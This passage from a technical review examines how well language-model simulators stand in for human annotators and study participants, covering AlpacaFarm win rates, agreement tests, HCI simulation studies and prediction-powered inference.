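3. The developers trained new assistants on the simulated comparisons and, for most methods, on the human ones too.
4. The simulated annotators, now without the added reversals, judged the assistants trained in simulation. People judged those trained on human comparisons.

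On 805 new instructions, the judges compared each assistant's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. An assistant's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won.

On single pairs, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a held-out crowdworker did so 66% of the time. If everyone picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the kappas are only 0.30 and 0.32. The simulator thus predicted the majority's preference about as well as one more crowdworker would, but a single crowdworker does not predict the others' preferences very reliably.

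Spearman's correlation between the simulated and human win rates was 0.98 across eleven systems. The table lists the systems that have both win rates. Best-of-1,024 uses the reward model to pick the best of 1,024 answers. Expert iteration trains the assistant on answers picked this way, and Binary FeedME trains it on the preferred answer from each pair.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
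|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA 7B with 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA 7B with 10,000 example answers (the starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B alone | 11.3% | 6.5% |

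Simulation and human feedback rank the assistants in nearly the same order, but the win rates differ by 5.9 points on average. The developers didn't train GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so only the judges differed for these two, and the simulated judges rated them 9.2 and 8.5 points higher than people did. PPO's win rate was 8.3 points lower in simulation. A developer relying on simulation would have concluded that the PPO assistant was worse than Davinci003, but people preferred the PPO assistant trained on human labels to Davinci003.

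Researchers choosing a method care more about how much it improves on the starting point. For PPO, the gain in simulation was close to the gain with people, at 10.1 points against 10.8. The simulation was less accurate for the other methods. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, and Binary FeedME showed no change in simulation but lost 6.4 points with people.

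The correlation of 0.98 is also raised by easy comparisons, since almost any judge would put GPT-4 above an untrained LLaMA 7B. If only the systems that the developers trained are counted, the table has six systems with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.94. That pair is the two versions of LLaMA 7B trained on example answers, whose win rates are so close that chance could explain the swap.

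### Faithful labels and useful labels

The rank correlation concerns methods that researchers would then apply to human labels, so it doesn't show that they can do without those labels. AlpacaFarm tested that separately by having people judge assistants trained with PPO on different labels.

| Source of the training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt, without added noise | 50% |
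| The 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of answers reversed | 43% |
| None (the starting point) | 44% |

Training on the noisy simulated labels brought no improvement. The developers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A simulator has to be roughly as inconsistent as people are to predict how a method will behave with human labels, and labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human labels. The inconsistency is only harmful when the goal is to train an assistant for release. Reversing a quarter of the answers lowers agreement with the majority from 65% to 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 35 = 57.5%, which is not far above guessing.

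Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because people were inconsistent too and their labels worked best. A label differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulator and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. Human labels presumably worked better than GPT-4's because their errors scatter around what people want, while GPT-4's labels consistently favor something slightly different. The assistant trained on human labels may also have had an advantage because its judges seem to have come from the same small group of crowdworkers as its labelers.

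The results come from short, single-turn instructions and one small base model. The developers also assume a labeller much more capable than the assistant being trained, which a company building the most capable model available does not have.

### Agreement checks on current models

Language models now do much of this labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, gave language models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs. For harder tasks, it used models that could search the web.

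Many recent checks of such labels measure only agreement on single pairs. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), for example, compares models' choices with stored human choices on a subset of 1,000 test items, and cites the result to justify using the models in both training and evaluation. Agreement was higher when the models scored each answer separately than when they chose between two.

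The usual reference point is an early result by Zheng, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises as over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat. Newer models don't necessarily reach that figure on harder material. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts each judged 100 samples of two models' work. GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority's overall preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance alone would give GPT-5-Thinking about 56% agreement and Gemini about 64%, probably because Gemini gave the more common verdict more often.

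Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports 76.7% agreement on predicted citation impact, from 46 matches in 60 comparisons. The 95% interval is about 65% to 86%.

These studies often set the human ceiling too low. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched the majority of human annotators with a kappa of 0.591. The average kappa between two experts was 0.724, so the study puts the model at 82% of the ceiling. But this compares the model's agreement with a majority to one expert's agreement with another, which favors the model. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against this comparison. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura and colleagues found that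 using the majority label of three human coders raised the models' agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of annotators. If the effect were as large in the UX study, GPT-5.5 would be at about 71% of the ceiling.

Models also agree with each other more than people do. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research ideas, with ties allowed. The two models gave the same answer 82.0% of the time, while two people did so only 44.0% of the time. Each model matched people about 64% of the time. Most disagreements involved ties, and people and models rarely chose opposite winners. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reported agreement above 90% between models and close to 80% between people on 300 pairs of answers.

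A second model's approval is therefore weak evidence that labels match human preferences. Pooling models doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight language models predicted those preferences less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human choices.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

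None of these percentages shows how close to people is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or no:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they work out what share of the other people agree with that person, and what share agree with the model.
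3. They count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost, and is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

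Suppose three skilled employees of the shop and a model each compare 100 pairs of replies. The model does at least as well as one employee, Ana, on 85 pairs, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 80. The model wins against Ana if its 85% is significantly higher than her 80% minus an allowance of 15 percentage points, which is 65%. With 100 pairs, it is. Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

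Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. This is the task most like RLHF labelling. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. AlpacaFarm's developers had treated similar figures as a good match. But failing the test doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. MT-Bench has only about two experts per item, so setting one aside usually leaves only one opinion to compare against, and Calderon and colleagues note that disagreement among annotators makes a pass less likely.

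Their test also needs the same people to label every item, while preference data often come from large groups who each judge a few pairs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replace one of the three with the model's label. Agreement among the labels, measured by Krippendorff's α, may fall by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement:

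ε = 0.1 × (1 − α among people)

The model passes if the loss stays within this margin in at least 95% of the samples. In simulations with known correct labels, about 100 items were usually enough. On a set of images with known contents, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). Counting only each model's best prompt for each dataset raised this to 47.3%, though choosing prompts after seeing the results overstates the models' performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on judging the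 sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about persuasion.

Annotators agreed little in MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers. Their α was 0.28, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.07. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the average α to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.24. For most of the datasets about generated images, video and speech, human agreement was between 0.01 and 0.12. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and otherwise collecting better human labels before considering a replacement.

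## Human-computer interaction: reproducing study findings, and the case against replacing participants

HCI researchers judge simulated participants by whether a study run with them produces the same finding as a study run with people. Each choice an annotator makes is useful because it can help train a reward model, but a user study uses individual answers as evidence about users in general. A shop might run a study to learn whether a new returns page takes more effort than the old one, or whether a confusing label causes more trouble than a slow form. Sometimes it also learns something it never asked about, such as that many customers are returning gifts and never had an order number.

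Simulated participants can give ratings close to people's and still fail to reproduce a study's finding. Suppose people rate the effort of using the old page at 40 out of 100 and the new page at 50. If simulated participants rate both pages at 45, they are only five points off on each but miss the difference between them. Ratings of 20 and 30 would be 20 points too low on each page but would reproduce the 10-point difference.

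*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) turns this check into a benchmark. The researchers rebuild published experiments, check every extracted number against the original paper, and have language models answer the same trials. Fixed statistical code, rather than a language model, then compares the results with the published ones. Other researchers run a new study with people and repeat it in simulation. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) did this with 30 people and GPT-4o to see how well algorithms learn a person's writing style over repeated interactions. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's writing and judgement, which kept it from simulating the participants accurately.

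### Forecasting how hard a task feels

HCI researchers often measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The sum of the six ratings is the workload score. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, tested whether a language model can forecast these ratings before anyone has done the task.

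They recruited 162 people, 54 for each of three tasks. One group wrote emails using details from an attachment, another bought items on mock shopping sites, and the third solved mysteries by asking a chatbot for files. Everyone did their task in three versions, each with a different scenario:

- The plain version had no added obstacles.
- The harder version made the task itself more complex. On the shopping site, for example, single items were out of stock, so people had to work out that they needed a multipack.
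- The badly presented version added needless trouble. The shopping site showed item names only when the cursor was over a picture, and replaced "Small" and "Large" with numbers that a separate guide explained.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks under four sets of instructions. It acted either as an AI estimating a person's workload or as an imagined person, and it either read the materials or did the task, for example by operating the live website. Doing the task as an imagined person gave the highest correlation with people's ratings on all three tasks, up to 0.834 for the chatbot. The table shows total workload under that set of instructions.

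| Task | Rated by | Plain | Harder | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| | Simulation | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| | Simulation | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| | Simulation | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The simulation correctly found that both altered versions took more effort than the plain one. But on the website, people found bad presentation the most tiring, while the simulation gave the harder task the highest workload. The simulation also reversed the order for email, although the difference among people was small and not statistically significant. Both reversals appeared with all four sets of instructions, and the email reversal also appeared with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The simulated shopper never mentioned the hidden item names, which may be why it underrated the workload of the badly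 presented site.

This problem is hard to see from the correlation of 0.834, because Kuo and colleagues calculated it over 54 averages that covered all six ratings as well as the three versions. Chatting to a bot takes thought but hardly any physical effort, and a model that captured only this difference would probably already achieve a fair correlation. The simulation also compared tasks badly. Among the plain versions, people found email the most demanding and the website the least, but the simulation reversed this order. This comparison is rougher because different people did each task, but the gap between the human scores of 288 and 122 is large.

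The researchers suggest rescaling the simulated scores with a straight line fitted to human ratings. This brings the scores closer to the human level but can't change which version scores higher. They also fitted and tested the line on the same ratings, so the error on a new task might be larger.

They advise using the simulation to compare a design with its own earlier version, and being careful when comparing two different changes. The shop could check whether a new feature makes its returns page more tiring, but not which of two new features is worse. Even comparing a design with its earlier version needs more evidence, because both altered versions were deliberately made worse, like the bad recommender in *ConvApparel*. With a typical redesign, nobody knows in advance whether the workload will rise or fall.

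### Predicting where people click

In a first-click test, people see a picture of a screen and click where they would go to complete a task, such as activating a membership. Design teams use these tests to check whether a page directs people correctly. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 12 such studies, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in total, that organisations had run for their own purposes on UXtweak, a user-research platform. GPT-4.1 received each task, the picture, a list of clickable areas and a description of the participants, and predicted how many clicks each area would get.

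GPT-4.1 and real participants clicked the same area most often in 71% of tasks, but their overall distributions of clicks differed significantly in 53%. Real participants clicked on an average of 9.0 different areas per task, compared with 5.4 for simulated participants. The great majority of GPT-4.1's clicks usually went to one area, which was always related in meaning to the task but wasn't always the one people chose.

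Design teams run these tests largely to find wrong turns, so correctly predicting the most popular choice is of limited use. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers click on "Returns", 25% on "Contact us" and 15% on "My orders". A simulator that puts 95% of the clicks on "Returns" has the right favourite, but it shows only 5% of customers clicking elsewhere when the real figure is 40%. Kuric and colleagues found errors of this kind in the simulations, which often left out areas that came second or third among people. Real participants misread labels, expected banners to be clickable, or went to the contact page when the screen didn't offer what they needed.

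The researchers tried several remedies. GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning spread its clicks over 6.5 areas but matched people's choices no better. Descriptions of the actual participants worked no better than generic ones. Simulating each participant separately, with an individual profile, gave much worse and less varied results than asking for the whole group at once. Nearly all the simulated people clicked on the same area, and the distribution differed significantly from the human one in 96% of tasks.

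The simulated participants also answered the studies' follow-up questions, and their most common answer matched the real participants' on half of the multiple-choice and rating questions. They gave favourable ratings whatever the question, whereas real participants' ratings ranged from near-unanimous praise to clear dislike. Some simulated participants complained about loading times, although they had seen only a still picture.

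The 53% figure is weak evidence of how large the differences were, because a large study can make even a small difference statistically significant. The researchers also didn't compare one half of the human participants with the other, so there is no human ceiling to compare the 71% with. With nearly 290 people per study on average, the two halves would probably have had the same favourite in most tasks. The list of clickable areas made the test easier for GPT-4.1 because it included everything that people had clicked on, and a designer with a new screen doesn't have such a list.

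However, the study covers only two models, both older than the GPT-6 models that Huang tested, and each result comes from a single run. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which presumably has a commercial interest in research with real people. Their general conclusion that simulated participants are "untenable" goes well beyond what these tests can show.

### Matching a level and matching a change

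Rel-A.I. (Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang and others, 2025) is a set of experiments on when people rely on an AI's answer. In one of them, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, with wording such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They chose whether to use the agent's answer or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects and the wording expressed three levels of confidence, so the published result is a table of 15 reliance rates.

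Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In the more careful of their two procedures, they presented the two options in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to relying on the agent. They then measured two kinds of error. The level error is the average gap between the simulated and the human rate. The effect error concerns differences between subjects:

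effect error = average of |(sₐ − s_b) − (hₐ − h_b)|

Here, s is the simulated rate, h is the human rate, and a and b are two subjects with the same confidence level. The table shows three of the rates for confident wording.

| Subject | People | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 43.2% |
| Law | 83.3% | 33.4% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.6% |

Mistral Small's reliance rates for mathematics and law are both nearly 50 points too low. Its two rates differ by 9.8 points and the human rates by 6.8, so the effect error is only 3 points. Its rate for philosophy is the closest of the three to the human rate, but the effect error for mathematics and philosophy is larger, at 10.4 points. People relied on the agent about 1 point more for mathematics, while Mistral Small relied on it 9.4 points more for philosophy.

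The next table gives the averages over all 15 rates and all 30 pairs, in percentage points.

| | Level error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Same rate for every subject | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| A second group of people (estimated) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Mistral Small had the lowest errors of the four models in this procedure, but its effect error of 8.3 points was still higher than that of a rule that predicts no differences between subjects. The rule gives every subject the average human rate for that level of confidence. In the other procedure, where models typed out their decision, the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B chose to look up every answer. Its level error was 50.1 points, but its effect error was only 4.6 because it also showed no differences between subjects. A low effect error is therefore meaningful only if it is lower than the error from predicting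 no effect.

The simulators did better on the effect of confident wording. Averaged over the subjects, people relied on the agent 9% of the time when it sounded unsure and 87% when it sounded certain. For Mistral Small the figures were 11% and 43%, so it got the direction right, but its effect was 32 points instead of 77. Rank correlations were high, at 0.84 for Mistral Small and 0.87 for Qwen2.5 72B, because the effect is big enough to largely determine the order of the 15 rates. A shop could have learned from these simulators that a confident tone makes customers rely more on its assistant, but not how much more or for which kinds of question.

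Improving one kind of agreement can worsen the other. When Wang and Hu gave Phi-3.5 mini a range of personas, its level error fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its effect error rose from 10.3 to 17.2. A developer who adjusted the instructions until the simulator's average rates resembled those of real people would have made it worse for comparing subjects.

The human results provide only a limited test, however. Only eight of the 30 differences between subjects were clearly distinguishable from zero, and in all eight people relied on the agent more for mathematics or algebra than for a humanities subject. Qwen2.5 7B got the direction right for seven of them, but simply predicting more reliance for mathematics and algebra would have got all eight right. The figures for a second group of people were calculated as if every answer were independent, because Rel-A.I. published no individual answers.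 The researchers also had to guess which wording had gone with which question, and they tested no leading commercial model, so stronger models may well do better.

### Pilots, early designs and risky studies

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and reports and three commercial products that tested or offered replacements for human participants. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned faster or larger studies as a possible benefit. Eight mentioned lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six the protection of participants from harm. Ten were broadly in favour of substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. Dillion and others, for example, thought language models might be most useful for particular topics, tasks, research stages and groups of people.

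Kuo and colleagues want developers to use simulations to find a design's worst faults, so that paid participants spend their time on more mature designs. They say they don't want to replace user studies. They compare their forecasts to weather forecasts, which people find useful despite the errors, and suggest giving a level of confidence with each forecast. For some uses, real people can't replace the simulation. Their Gmail extension marks unread emails by how much effort a reply will take, so that someone looking after children can answer the easy ones first. Asking the user to answer each email and then rate the effort would defeat the purpose.

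Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, interviewed 19 researchers experienced in qualitative work, most of whom were uncomfortable with using language models to produce research data. Some would still consider using simulated participants to try out interview questions or to teach students to interview. One suggested simulating members of hate groups, whom a researcher might not feel safe meeting. The interviewees didn't agree on any of these uses. One warned that testing questions on a simulated participant could steer a project towards topics that real participants would never have raised.

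Kuric and colleagues correctly object that a simulated pilot has the same errors as a full simulated study, but some of those errors are easier to catch than others. If a simulated customer complains that the returns button is hard to find, a designer can look at the page and decide within a minute whether the complaint is right. If simulated customers report no trouble, the designer has learned little, since simulations have overlooked hidden item names and the wrong turns that people take. The shop can reasonably use a simulated pilot to find possible problems, but not to rule any out.

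Some experiments would be unethical to run on people, and Aher and others gave the example of testing what to say to a person who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues accept that the technical faults of current models don't weaken this reason for using simulations. But simulation may only move the risk to someone else. If the simulated person reacts differently from a real one, the harm falls on those who later hear the recommended words. Studies too dangerous to run with people also have no human results to check a simulation against, so researchers would have the least evidence where mistakes do the most harm. A simulation could more safely help them choose which approach to test first in a closely supervised study.

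### What participants do besides answering

Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles, which better models might remove, from conflicts that would remain even with a very good model. The practical obstacles include invented facts, a narrow range of opinions, and attitudes that stay fixed after training. Another is that text is a poor substitute for measures such as reaction times.

The remaining conflicts begin with what the researchers call representation and inclusion. People who take part in research can refuse a question, withdraw, complain or report abuse to the authorities. They lose that power when simulated participants replace them. If the shop wanted its returns page to work for blind customers, even a simulator that predicted all their answers would leave the developers to decide what to ask and which complaints to act on. This objection is about who has a say, so improving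 the simulator's accuracy cannot resolve it.

The objection is strongest when a group has a stake in the outcome and would otherwise have no voice, and weak when a shop is choosing between two positions for a button. A person who earns a few dollars by clicking through a mock website has little influence on the design anyway, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise participation in name only. The objection also doesn't rule out simulations that the people concerned have agreed to. Agnew and colleagues suggest that participants could help to set the agenda and monitor whether their substitutes represent them properly.

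The worry about representation is partly about accuracy, because simulations can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Seshadri and colleagues found this with speakers of different dialects in tests of agents. A researcher interviewed by Kapania and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play a low-income Latina student entering an elite university, then an entering student with no stated background. The first simulated student described a community mainly in terms of what it lacked, while the second had started preparing early and had plenty of support.

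*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) criticises instructions such as "act as a Black woman" for treating a social group as if it were uniform, and recommends describing a person's circumstances instead. That may reduce stereotypes, but another interviewee who supplied an extensive background found that the model mostly repeated it. Better simulators, especially ones trained on what members of a group have said, might help more.

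Agnew and colleagues' third value is understanding. When a participant rates a website design two out of seven, the researcher takes the rating as a preference because they can imagine giving the same answer for the same reason. Agnew and colleagues contrast this with an alien that enters the laboratory, moves the mouse and happens to register a two. Nobody could tell whether that rating reflected a preference. A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human writing, but its ratings don't come from having used the website as a person would.

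This matters more for explanations than for predictions. A simulator with a good record of predicting workload would be useful however it produced its ratings. But a correct prediction doesn't show that people arrive at their ratings in the same way. Lin compares this to digital and mechanical clocks, which can show the same time through quite different mechanisms. If a simulated shopper reports frustration with the discount code, the shop has a reason to check the code, but it doesn't have a finding about its customers.

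### Being surprised

Qualitative researchers often interview people mainly to learn something they didn't expect. Kapania and colleagues asked each researcher they interviewed to bring a transcript from a recent study, describe one of its participants to GPT-4 Turbo, and question the simulated participant for 30 to 45 minutes. Many were surprised at first by how closely the answers resembled what real people had told them, and the differences became clear only after several questions.

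One researcher had assumed that ride-sharing apps give drivers little information about their own work. Some real drivers disagreed, saying they had all the information they needed, but the simulated driver didn't challenge the assumption. Another researcher had interviewed an occupational therapist who said at first that staff avoid separating people with dementia from other residents. By the fourth day, the therapist admitted that staff often separate them. The simulated participants tended to stay with the textbook answer.

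Averages can hide this weakness. If one customer in 20 is returning a gift, a simulator that never mentions gifts can still match most of the answers, but the shop would miss the one result that might have led it to change its page.

Better simulators could fix some of this. Language models don't inevitably agree with every question, since several of the simulators Huang tested pushed back more often than people do. Training on real conversations could also make simulators give rare answers more often. But a surprising answer from a simulator could reflect a real need or be invented, and the transcript won't show which. In the first-click studies, GPT-4.1 suggested many improvements that no real participant had asked for. If a simulator suggested that gifts cause trouble, the shop would still have to ask customers whether that's true.

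The interviews identify kinds of failure to look for but don't measure how common they are. The researchers knew they were questioning a language model, and many were sceptical from the start. Some feared such tools would make their methods look dispensable. All of them used the same model, now an old one, with simple instructions. A blind comparison, in which researchers didn't know which transcripts were real, would be a fairer test of how often they notice the difference.

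### Validating on questions already answered

Lin's substitution fallacy is the most general argument against replacing participants. Researchers can't assume that a model's answers match those of the people they want to study, so they have to compare the model's answers with human data. Once they have that data, they no longer need the model's answers. If they skip the comparison, they are relying on agreement in earlier studies, which may not hold for a new question or a later date. Agnew and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2018, which couldn't have predicted how much more social media users would worry about privacy after March of that year.

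Taken literally, the argument would rule out all forecasting, since people can check a forecasting method only on cases whose outcome they already know. If a simulator correctly picked the less tiring of two pages in 45 of the shop's last 50 studies, the shop would have good reason to trust it on another, similar pair. The shop would still need to know how similar the new pair must be. *Synthetic TLX* suggests that it may have to be very similar. Even with the same participants, questionnaire and type of website, the simulation correctly predicted that each change added work but was wrong about which change added more.

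Researchers could measure this by recording the simulator's forecasts before they run new studies with people, much as the ContextSim team did for a recommender. A long record of such forecasts would answer much of Lin's objection for routine questions. Newer training data would help with outdated attitudes, although researchers would have to rebuild at least part of the record for each new model. Neither would help with a question nobody has thought to ask, and a sudden event can change people's views before any model has been trained on data about it.

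Lin wants researchers to use simulation as a supplement and confirm its results with human data. Some researchers go further and use a small human sample to correct the simulated answers statistically. Kuo and colleagues' aims are compatible with Lin's position, since they expect people to test the final designs. The practical disagreement is over how many human studies a developer could skip if simulation had a good record of reproducing human findings.

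### How HCI papers check simulated participants

*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers about language models published from 2020 to 2024 at CHI, the leading HCI conference. Eleven of them used models as participants or users, and ten of those gave both a written justification and some experimental validation.

That is a high proportion, but Pang and colleagues counted user studies, human assessments and computational analyses as validation, not only comparisons with the people being simulated. For instance, one of the eleven papers describes a tool that gives writers feedback from simulated readers. Writers could find it helpful in a user study even if real readers would have said something quite different. Pang and colleagues don't report how many of the eleven papers reproduced a finding from a study with people.

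Even direct comparisons with people vary a great deal. In one of the eleven papers, Hämäläinen and others had GPT-3 answer questions about experiencing video games as art and concluded that its answers were believable, which is a weaker result than reproducing a finding. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists the checks used in similar work from several fields. One paper on simulated small-scale societies compared its results with human ones only qualitatively, while another paper compared average willingness to pay and sensitivity to price with survey data.

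*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) sorts papers by whether they compare whole distributions of answers or only summaries such as averages or group percentages. It puts eleven papers in the stricter category and checks whether each directly compared the raw human and simulated answers. The main fault in the first-click studies was that the simulated participants were far too alike, which comparing averages alone couldn't have revealed.

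## The view that simulated answers should be corrected with human data

Developers often validate a simulator once and then rely on its answers in later studies. They can instead include a small human sample in every study, use it to measure the simulator's error there, and remove that error from the result. They then don't have to certify the simulator in advance. A poor simulator saves little money, but it doesn't bias their conclusions.

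The argument for correcting simulated answers with human data is that a good validation score does not guarantee accurate estimates. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a test by Egami and others in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When those labels replaced human ones, a regression estimate was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Small errors can have this effect when they are related to what the study compares, as when a simulator always favours long-winded replies.

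### How the correction works

Suppose the shop wants to know how many of last month's 20,000 chats solved the customer's problem. It asks 200 randomly chosen customers and has a simulator label every transcript.

- Of the 200 customers, 70% say that the assistant solved their problem.
- The simulator ticks "solved" on 88% of those same 200 chats.
- It ticks "solved" on 85% of all 20,000.

The simulator is 18 points too generous on the chats where the shop can compare. Its labels are still informative, because it rated these 200 chats more favourably than the rest. The random draw probably included a few more easy chats than usual, so the human average of 70% is probably a little high. The corrected estimate lowers it:

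corrected estimate = H + λ (S_all − S_shared)

Here H is the human average, S_all is the simulator's average on all the items, and S_shared is its average on the items that people also answered. The weight λ sets how much of the difference S_all − S_shared is added to H. A weight of 1 gives 70 + (85 − 88) = 67%, a weight of 0.5 gives 68.5%, and a weight of 0 leaves the human average at 70%.

The simulator's bias affects both simulated averages, so it cancels in the subtraction. Over many random draws of 200 chats, S_shared would average to S_all. The bracketed difference would therefore average zero, and the corrected estimate would have the same average as the human-only estimate. This holds for any simulator and any weight fixed in advance. The estimate from any single draw can still be off, as it can with people alone.

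The correction doesn't work if the shop hears only from customers who volunteer, because the human average is then biased and the bracket no longer averages zero. The shop also can't use the same human answers both to train the simulator and to correct it. Song, Kluger and colleagues call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). A simulator makes smaller errors on chats it was trained on than on others, so the correction comes out too small and the confidence interval too narrow.

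Nakamura and colleagues object that such methods assume one true label for every item. This matters less here if the shop wants the average of its customers' own verdicts, since customers don't have to agree for that average to be valid. The objection matters more when a few annotators stand in for everyone else, because the result then depends on who they are.

Statisticians call the bracket a control variate, a quantity with a known average that moves together with the estimate. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied control variates to evaluating language systems. The gain was small, as 100 human ratings with the technique gave an estimate as precise as 103 to 116 ratings without it. The current version is called prediction-powered inference, and *PPI++* (2023) added the adjustable weight.

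### What a simulator is worth in people

The correction is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. With unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is

variance = (σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n

where n is the number of human answers, σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them across items. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_S, which leaves

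variance = σ_H² (1 − ρ²) / n

Human answers alone would give a variance of σ_H²/n. With the best weight, n human answers are therefore as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human answers without a simulator, which is the effective sample size. The table shows the effective sample size for 200 human answers, assuming that simulated and human answers have equal variance.

| Correlation | Best weight | Weight fixed at 1 |
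|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.6 | 312 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the simulator adds the equivalent of 112 people, which partly answers Lin's point that researchers with human data no longer need a model. At 0.3 it adds only 20, and a fixed weight of 1 would be worse than having no simulator, because the simulator's random variation would add more noise than its information removes. Song and colleagues' general rule is that a weight of 1 helps only if the variance of the simulated answers is less than twice their covariance with the human ones. If the simulated and human answers vary equally, the correlation must be above 0.5. If the simulated answers have twice the standard deviation of the human ones, a weight of 1 can never help.

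High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. The shop's simulator matched 80% of customers' verdicts, with a kappa of 0.23, but its correlation with those verdicts was only 0.25. Combining its answers with verdicts from 100 customers would give an estimate as precise as one based on 107 customers alone.

Disagreement between human raters also limits the gain. In the study of second-language speaking, one rater's scores correlated at about 0.39 with another's. Even if a model perfectly predicted every speaker's average score, its predictions would correlate at only √0.39, or 0.62, with a single rater's scores. Those predictions could make 200 single ratings worth at most about 328.

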